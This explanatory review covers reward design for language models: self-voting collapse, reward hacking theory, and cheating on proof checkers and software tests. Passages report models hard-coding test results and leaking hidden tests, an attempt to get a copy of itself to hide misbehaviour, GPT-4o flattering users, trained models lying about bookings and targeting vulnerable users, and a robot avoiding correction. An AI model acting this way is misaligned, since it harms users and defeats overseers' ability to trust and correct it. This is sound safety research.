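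In one batch that Wilson and colleagues examined, the most common answer was wrong for 76 questions. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions. Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted correct labels and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the one from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% by a rule based on solution length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the correct direction.

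A consistent preference for one kind of answer is therefore more harmful than scattered mistakes. Rewards for confidence had a cosine of 0.90 in the same test, or 0.97 after correcting for length. Self-preference would probably be a consistent error, because the same preference affects every question. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail where many people share a misconception, since a model's errors would have a common direction. They haven't trained a model on such questions.

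Training with correct answers still worked better. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, training with votes had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points gained by training with correct answers. But the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with votes, compared with 9.9 with correct answers. Training with votes had mainly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it would otherwise have reached by a vote.

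### Do the gains come from the reward at all?

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that some models improve even when the rewards are random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a more recent test, the gains mostly disappeared.

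This is surprising because a random reward is equally likely to favour any solution, so its effects should cancel out on average. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues' own explanation involves clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one training step can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6% before the limit applies, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to do. For Qwen's mathematical models, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help them.

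The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random or incorrect rewards makes the model retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. On a test the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

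Other researchers argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models can gain from random rewards even outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the prompt elicits useful behaviour and some random updates happen to reinforce it. In one test, an OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens with random rewards, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

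Differences between experiments make the dispute harder to settle. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to prompt format. Leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can substantially change the starting score, so part of a later gain may come from learning the format. Zhao and colleagues report that random rewards made their model collapse.

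A gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from its own judgement. Voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by 36.7 points, but random rewards produced more than half that gain in a different set-up. The 15-point gain by Llama-3.1-8B is more convincing, because random rewards did little to improve Llama models. Wilson and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that the updates from votes pointed in the same direction as those from correct answers, while the updates from random rewards had no consistent relation to them.

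### How long self-judgement keeps helping

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes for longer. When they used DAPO, a collection of 17,398 difficult mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as it did when training on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice its starting level, and then collapsed. Meanwhile the reward suddenly rose, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

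A model that answers 0 to every question gets the highest possible reward, because all its solutions agree and each earns 1. This matches Africa and Ting's result, except that the reward here comes from agreement instead of the grade. If honest solutions match the most common answer 60% of the time, they earn an average of 0.6 per question, which is 0.4 less than answering 0 every time.

However, a model can't exploit a reward for agreement as easily as a reward based on its own grade. An inflated grade earns reward the first time the model gives one, but a stock answer of 0 earns nothing until it is the most common answer. If 31 of 32 solutions end in 12, the one ending in 0 gets no reward. A stock answer can become the most common more easily on hard questions, where the model's real attempts produce many different answers. If no other answer appears in more than 3 of the 32 solutions,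 4 solutions ending in 0 are enough. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that the model collapsed sooner on DAPO than on easier problems.

One of the three remedies they tried was to stop training early, using 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, as a test with known answers. Another was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. They could pick out the easiest problems without knowing the correct answers, by how strongly the model's solutions agreed.

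The third remedy was to let the starting model vote once and keep those labels fixed. Training was then much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Zhao and colleagues froze a confidence scorer instead, but after about 100 steps their model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. The two results are compatible because a fixed label rewards only one answer to each question, and adding text doesn't change whether the answer matches. A frozen confidence scorer accepts any text, so training can favor text that scores highly whether or not the answer is correct.

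Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the useful update.

Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the confidence score came from the current model. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) later tested models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and confidence rewards led to collapse in every setting. Voting helped only models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

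*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that accuracy fell sharply in three Qwen models trained with voting. Its own method rewards agreement across rephrased versions of a question, and accuracy stayed stable in the runs it describes. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to get reward by exploiting accidental features of the wording. But a model that answers 0 to every question would still give matching answers to the rephrased versions, so this useless policy may still get the highest reward.

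*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), by He, Zuo and colleagues, including several of TTRL's creators, compared many rewards based on votes or confidence. With all of them, performance rose and then eventually fell. When it fell depended mainly on the starting model, in particular on whether it was confident about the right answers. He and colleagues suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a low-compute test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

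They found one fairly safe use, brief training on a small set of questions. Shafayat and colleagues had seen the same on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, where the model soon settled on one answer to each question and accuracy stayed high. When all 32 solutions to a question agree, they get the same reward and none beats the average, so training stops changing the model. With thousands of new questions, some disagreement always remains, and the model can remove all of it by giving the same stock answer to every question.

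Better training beforehand can also make voting work where it previously failed. Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions. Rewarding the model by its own votes then improved it substantially. Training on the solutions without their reasoning didn't have this effect. The researchers had kept only solutions whose final answers were correct, so the model's votes became useful after it had learned from answers checked by someone else.

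## What happens when test results and user reactions are optimised hard?

When a check comes from outside the model, the model can't raise its reward by grading itself generously or agreeing with itself, but it can still learn to give wrong answers that pass the check. The main outside signals for language models are user reactions and automatic checks, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Both are proxies, and fairly simple mathematics explains some of what happens when an agent optimises a proxy hard.

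### When a reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L things and a robot whose reward counts only some of them. The person's utility, U(s), rises with the amount of each thing in the state of the world, s. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. The robot keeps changing the world to increase its reward, which is a proxy for the person's utility.

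Suppose a household robot can work up to 12 hours a week on the dishes, the laundry and the garden. If it spends a, b and c hours on them, the owner's utility is

U = √a + √b + √c

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a job is worth less than the one before. The robot's reward counts only the dishes and the laundry, so the proxy is √a + √b.

| Hours on dishes, laundry and garden | Proxy | Utility |
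|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the robot can fill six idle hours, so the proxy and the utility rise together. Once it is working all 12 hours, it can raise the proxy only by taking time from the garden. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, everything the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Here the garden ends up with zero hours, which leaves the owner worse off than at the peak but still better off than at the start.

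The damage depends on how low the neglected job's contribution to utility can fall. Suppose the third job is feeding the cat, and it contributes ln c instead of √c. With four hours for each job, utility is 5.39. With 0.1 hours for the cat and the rest split equally, the proxy is 4.88 and utility is 2.58. With 0.001 hours, the proxy rises only to 4.90, but utility falls to −2.01. Utility has no lower limit as the feeding time approaches zero, so the last small gains in the proxy reduce utility the most.

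A second theorem gives the general condition for this kind of loss. Suppose, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that a good omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. Then optimising the incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first and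 then fell. Proxies that counted any other pair also eventually led to a loss of utility.

An incomplete proxy can still be the right one for a while. In the robot's first schedule, another hour on the dishes or laundry is worth about twice as much as another hour in the garden, so a reward that ignores the garden still moves hours to where they are worth more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the things the person currently values most at the margin will improve utility near the starting state, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. Once the robot spends four hours on each job, another hour is worth the same on all three, so the owner should stop it or change the reward.

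This gives some support to Silver and Sutton's plan to let users correct the reward as they go. But the proof assumes that the owner can see the true state, that the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she intervenes, and that it doesn't hinder her. If the robot might also waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could ever make the true result worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

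J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, the functions disagree about which policy is better. In their example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes, the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
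| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes, the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

So a designer can sometimes leave out a room or ignore small differences in value. But the answers in the table are for a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can choose at random, the first proxy fails too. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans each of the other rooms 40% of the time, earns a lower proxy reward (0.8) but a higher true reward (1.8).

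Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two functions treats all policies as equally good. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly the best according to the proxy doesn't help. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always some useful unhackable proxy that isn't just the true reward in another form.

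These results are less serious than they sound. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that an agent is very unlikely to find. For example, a policy that solves climate change could have a low proxy reward and a high true one, but an agent learning to wash dishes won't find it. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

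*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what engineers worry about. The definition assumes a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

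Whether the household robot's final schedule, with no gardening, is an improvement depends on the baseline. It is better than the starting schedule, since utility rose from 4 to 4.90, but worse than spending four hours on each job.

### Why proof checkers work well

A proof checker misses very little. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write theorems and proofs as code, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows logically. A proof that the square of every odd number is odd covers infinitely many numbers, so it can't fail on an untested one.

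AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, got its reward from this kind of check. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of the Gemini language model translated about a million problems into Lean to give AlphaProof enough to practise on. When AlphaProof met a very hard problem, it trained further on variants of that problem. This is also called test-time reinforcement learning, but the reward came from Lean rather than from a vote among the program's own answers.

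AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, a medal-standard result (Google DeepMind, 2024). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), they noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

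The kernel doesn't check whether a Lean statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, 2 - 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a false claim into a provable one. Such mistakes matter a lot to someone who wants the original question answered, but they matter less in training, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still good practice at proving things.

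*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* goes too far in calling the outputs as reliable as the axioms of mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success without producing a theorem that had passed the kernel's normal check. Another command, `native_decide`, relies on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and people have exploited known bugs to prove False with it. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false statement, so such a bug would let a program "prove" every theorem it was given.

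Models do find such holes during training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) trained a model to write Lean proofs. The checker confirmed that the code was valid and that the final theorem still matched the question, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. This was useful because a proof may need extra definitions and intermediate results, but it also let the model cheat in several ways, and the paper reports severe reward hacking.

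The developers then wrote a program that breaks each proof into its parts and looks for forbidden ones. When they used it in the reward, cheating fell sharply. The problem had come from what they allowed the model to submit, not from the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends a stricter evaluator, comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and bans unsafe commands. Such fixes are practical because an engineer can state what a valid proof may contain without knowing how to prove the theorem.

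### Why software tests are weaker

Programmers usually check software by running it on a few chosen inputs and comparing the results with the ones they expect. They rarely prove that it is correct. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. If a hundred of them are tested, a program that only looked up the hundred expected results in a table would pass every test.

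*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Instead, it produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs.

SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, which took about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent gets a written specification and a set of tests that it can run as often as it likes. These check one feature at a time. A second set, which the agent never sees, checks whether the features work together. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group results, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure is

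Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but could do much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The gap that 90% of runs stayed below grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21). Letting agents keep improving their programs didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

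Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. A programmer who honestly tries to build a database may get every feature to work alone but fail to make them work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if lack of skill causes part of the gap. The memorised compiler is clearly a case of cheating, but the gap alone can't distinguish it from an honest failure. The gap does measure how much the visible tests overstate the quality of the program, which a customer would care about.

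### How often do models cheat on tests?

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often passed, and stronger models generally cheated more.

In *EvilGenie* (2025), by contrast, more capable reasoning models from Anthropic cheated less. The study also measured how often coding agents from three companies wrote the expected test results directly into their programs. The rates were 0%, 0.7% and 2.1% on clearly stated problems, and between 22% and 44% on ambiguous ones. The higher rates are all multiples of one ninth, so they may come from very few problems.

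*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that use tools. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited a loophole, GPT-4o did so in 0.9% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9%.

These findings may be consistent with each other. A more capable model can solve more ordinary problems honestly, so it would cheat less on them. On impossible problems, greater skill can't help it pass honestly, but it can help it find a way round the tests. Ambiguous problems are in between, because an honest program can satisfy the description and still fail the tests. *EvilGenie* also raises the possibility that cheating has moved to harder tasks rather than declined. If so, a low cheating rate on today's benchmark would be weak evidence of how a model behaves on problems it can't solve.

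Agents can pass many tests by cheating. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. The researchers asked three frontier models to pass the tests by cheating, without showing them the checking code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89. These numbers measure how weak the tests are, not how often a model would cheat unasked. Many tasks had several loopholes, so closing one could leave others open.

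### How cheating distorts a measured ability

Cheating also makes it hard to say how capable a model is. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

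METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treats detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, honestly succeeding twice, honestly failing twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so the estimate can change greatly depending on how cheating is counted.

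None of the three methods gives the right answer. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the numbers robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of its rivals.

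METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't lead METR to change any conclusions.

A company that trained a model on similar tasks would face the same choice about how to score its attempts. Rewarding every pass would strengthen the cheating, while punishing detected cheating might teach the model either to work honestly or to cheat in ways nobody notices. METR says it was somewhat reassured because the bad behaviour was easy to see, and that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of it. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

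### OpenAI's thumbs-up signal

Most chatbot requests come with no test for the answer, so a company can instead ask the user to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Silver and Sutton count such reactions as grounded.

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

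OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover things like whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

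A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while each new signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher and takes 20% of the total weight.

| New signals | Weight left for the main signal | Advantage of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.06 |

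An engineer who tested any one of the three new signals alone would find that the model still preferred honest answers. The preference reverses only when all three are present. This is only an analogy, because some of the real changes weren't reward signals.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, but none that could have blocked the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the test results over their impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

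The trial with users was a weak check because it partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and the trial. The evaluation of the game-playing agent SIMA 2 had a similar problem, since the same model judged both its training and its results.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who is angry with her sister may enjoy an answer that takes her side and rate it well that day, then regret the quarrel a month later.

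We only have OpenAI's own account, and we need an experiment to separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes, which the account doesn't do.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users. A copy of the same model gave this feedback in three of the four situations below, and GPT-4o-mini gave it in the other. After each round, the researchers trained the model to give more answers like those rated very good and fewer like those rated very bad.

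| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that it had booked the ticket, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly with whatever view the user seems to hold |

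The model behaved well in nearly all these situations before training, apart from some cases in the third. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar changes.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug abuse. So in another experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and to treat the rest properly. It could identify them from background information, such as that a user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The effect remained when the researchers used less obvious clues.

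Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 on average and harmful encouragement 0.2, while vulnerable users rate good advice 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9. An agent that can tell the two groups apart would then get the highest ratings by giving good advice to ordinary users and harmful encouragement to vulnerable ones.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.790 |
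| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.214 |
| Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only | 0.802 |

The targeted policy earns the most, so training favours it. A company that watched only the average would see a slight improvement in satisfaction.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often didn't reveal the problem either, because models that had learned to manipulate users scored about the same as before. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. We would expect this if nothing in the test questions suggests that the user is vulnerable.

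Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They added examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats but improved the model's scores on the safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about tickets and learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

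The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although they had not trained it on written reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The reasoning also quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good. It rarely showed openly harmful motives without that excuse.

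No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of their simulated users were unrealistic. Conversations were only one or two exchanges long. The study therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of vulnerable users if one exists. It does not show how many such people there are or how they would rate a real chatbot.

One of its arguments is a problem for Silver and Sutton. The model usually doesn't know its paid raters individually, so it can exploit only weaknesses they share. A user reveals a lot about herself as she talks, and the model can adapt to her. Moving from expert raters to users therefore makes the reward more grounded, but also gives the agent more information about the person it has to please.

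### Which signal is easiest to satisfy without the goal?

| Signal | What it checks | A way to satisfy it without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a proof follows from the axioms | Exploit a bug or change what surrounds the theorem |
| Software tests | Whether a program works on chosen inputs | Memorise the expected results |
| User reaction | How the user feels about what she has seen so far | Flatter her or hide a failure |

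A mature proof checker is the hardest of the three to fool, followed by software tests. User reactions are probably the easiest, because a model can improve them with a pleasant sentence, without finding a technical flaw. This ranking is a judgement, since the studies used different models and measures and no one has measured it directly.

The damage a trick does also depends on how widely it works. A table of memorised results passes the tests for only one program, while flattery works on many people and subjects, and a serious bug in a proof checker can be exploited for every theorem. A rare bug in a proof checker can therefore do more damage to training than a common weakness in the tests for a single task. Once engineers find the bug, they can fix it for every theorem, but they have no comparable fix for people's liking of praise.

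The signals that are hardest to game apply to the fewest tasks. Lean can't check a holiday plan or advice about a quarrel, but users can react to both. Silver and Sutton want agents to move from closed problems into the wider world, where rewards will often be easier to earn without doing the task well.

Sometimes a better measurement is available. Users in the booking experiment rated the chatbot before they could discover that they had no ticket. An airline's booking record would be at least as grounded as their ratings, and a reassuring message wouldn't change it. But the record wouldn't show whether the user had wanted that flight, and a model with access to the airline's computers might learn to change the record instead.

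## Which designs stop an agent from gaining by a false reward?

An airline can protect its booking record with passwords and separate computers. Everitt and colleagues don't expect such barriers to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most of them. They look for designs in which an agent would gain nothing by tampering with its reward, even if it could. For a model that grades its own answers, one such design is to ignore the grade, as Africa and Ting did in one of their conditions. Most agents need something more complicated, because their reward has to depend on things they can affect.

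### Planning with the present reward function

Suppose the table-clearing robot can overwrite its reward program. If it compares plans by the rewards it would actually receive, overwriting wins, since the new program would pay 1 for a table full of dishes. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different comparison, for agents that can rewrite all their own code. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the result with the reward function it has now:

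Ordinary agent at step k: maximise R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

Schmidhuber's agent at step k: maximise R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

Θ_k is the reward program in use at step k. The current program assigns 0 to a future with dishes on the table, regardless of the reward an overwritten program would give it.

Such an agent may still resist corrections. Suppose the present program mistakenly gives a reward of 1 for each dish in the sink, and the robot moves four dishes a day. The owner will fix the program this evening if the robot comes to its charging dock. After the fix, the robot would load the dishwasher tomorrow, which scores 0 under the present program. A robot that foresees this calculates a total of 4 for docking and 8 for staying away, so it stays away.

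Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy from research on agents that people can safely interrupt. The robot plans as if it will always follow its present program, even though it won't. It then scores both plans at 8 and has no reason to avoid the dock. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the starting reward function is wrong and the user can correct it. An agent that foresees the correction would avoid the user and gather rocks, while one that ignores the coming change would walk past the user, receive the correction and gather diamonds. However, the second agent has no reason to seek the correction, so the design works best when the agent is likely to pass the user anyway.

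Some common algorithms may ignore future changes to the reward function by default. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will later do whatever looks best now, and Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that it ignores such changes. Some variants of a similar method, SARSA, learn from the actions the agent really takes later, so they may learn to protect the present reward function. That could be useful if accidents are a bigger danger than a designer's mistakes.

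The design assumes that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's choices. If other people or machines can read the program, the robot might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. The larger objection is that the design protects the agent's rule from tampering but doesn't improve it. It also doesn't solve the problem of the photograph taped over the lens, because the current program gives full reward for a picture of a bare table.

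### Rewarding what the agent believes

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent's reward should depend on what it knows about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that plans with a model of the world usually keeps a belief state, a summary of everything it has seen and done. A robot that tapes a photograph of a clear table over its lens may still know that the dishes are there. If its belief state puts a 5% probability on a clear table, a reward equal to that probability is 0.05, however good the photograph looks. After the robot has cleared the table and checked it through an uncovered lens, the reward might be 0.98.

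The reward function has to read the belief state correctly. In a neural network, this state is a list of numbers whose meaning can change during training. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the other. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose that the agent plan with its present model and present reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing either. If the reward function still misreads some belief states, the agent can earn reward by entering them.

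The beliefs must also be about the right things. Keeping track of hidden dishes can help a model predict future images if the photograph may come off later. If the photograph stays on for good and no other sensor detects the dishes, remembering them doesn't improve any prediction. A belief state also can't contain more than the robot's history reveals, so a robot that knocked a cup behind the cereal box without noticing would wrongly believe that the table was clear.

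This reward is partly self-assessed, because it depends on the agent's own picture of the world. It should be harder to inflate than a grade, since the model also has to make correct predictions. But that protection depends on training the model only to predict. If the same training also adjusts the beliefs to raise the reward, the robot could learn to believe a table is clear when it isn't. Everitt and colleagues argue for both designs with diagrams and leave building and testing the agents to later work.

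### Why more of the same feedback doesn't help

An agent may not learn to recognise false rewards even if it collects many of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one because of sensor errors or software bugs. They found that traditional methods do badly even under strong simplifying assumptions and when the agent tries to allow for the errors.

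Suppose the robot gets a reading of 1 both when it clears the table and when it covers the lens. One reading is false, and the robot doesn't know which. If it spends a fraction f of its time with the lens covered and the rest clearing the table, its true reward is f if the covered-lens reading is genuine and 1 − f if the table-clearing reading is. No choice of f guarantees more than half. Repeating either action produces another 1, so to find out which reading is false, the robot needs information about one of the situations that doesn't come through its sensors in that situation.

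Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues investigated two partial solutions. The first is to give the agent richer data, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a goal from what people do. They found that this can sometimes completely solve the problem of systematic sensor errors. The second is randomness, which makes the agent optimise less hard. Suppose 100 plans have an observed reward of at least 0.8. For 95 of them, the observed and true rewards are both 0.8, while the other five have an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that picks the plan with the highest observed reward gets a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random from the 100 gets 0.76 on average, although it still picks a worthless plan 5% of the time. Randomness would hardly help if most of the 100 plans had false rewards.

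### Feedback on actions the agent didn't take

An agent can get independent information by asking about an action before taking it. The robot could describe each plan to its owner and wait for her score before acting, so that no action could corrupt its own score. But she would have to approve every movement in advance. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get a similar effect without the wait.

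At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for an approval score for the other. Training then makes the action it asked about more or less likely, according to that score. The two actions may be the same, but whether the agent is tampering at that step doesn't depend on which action it asks about.

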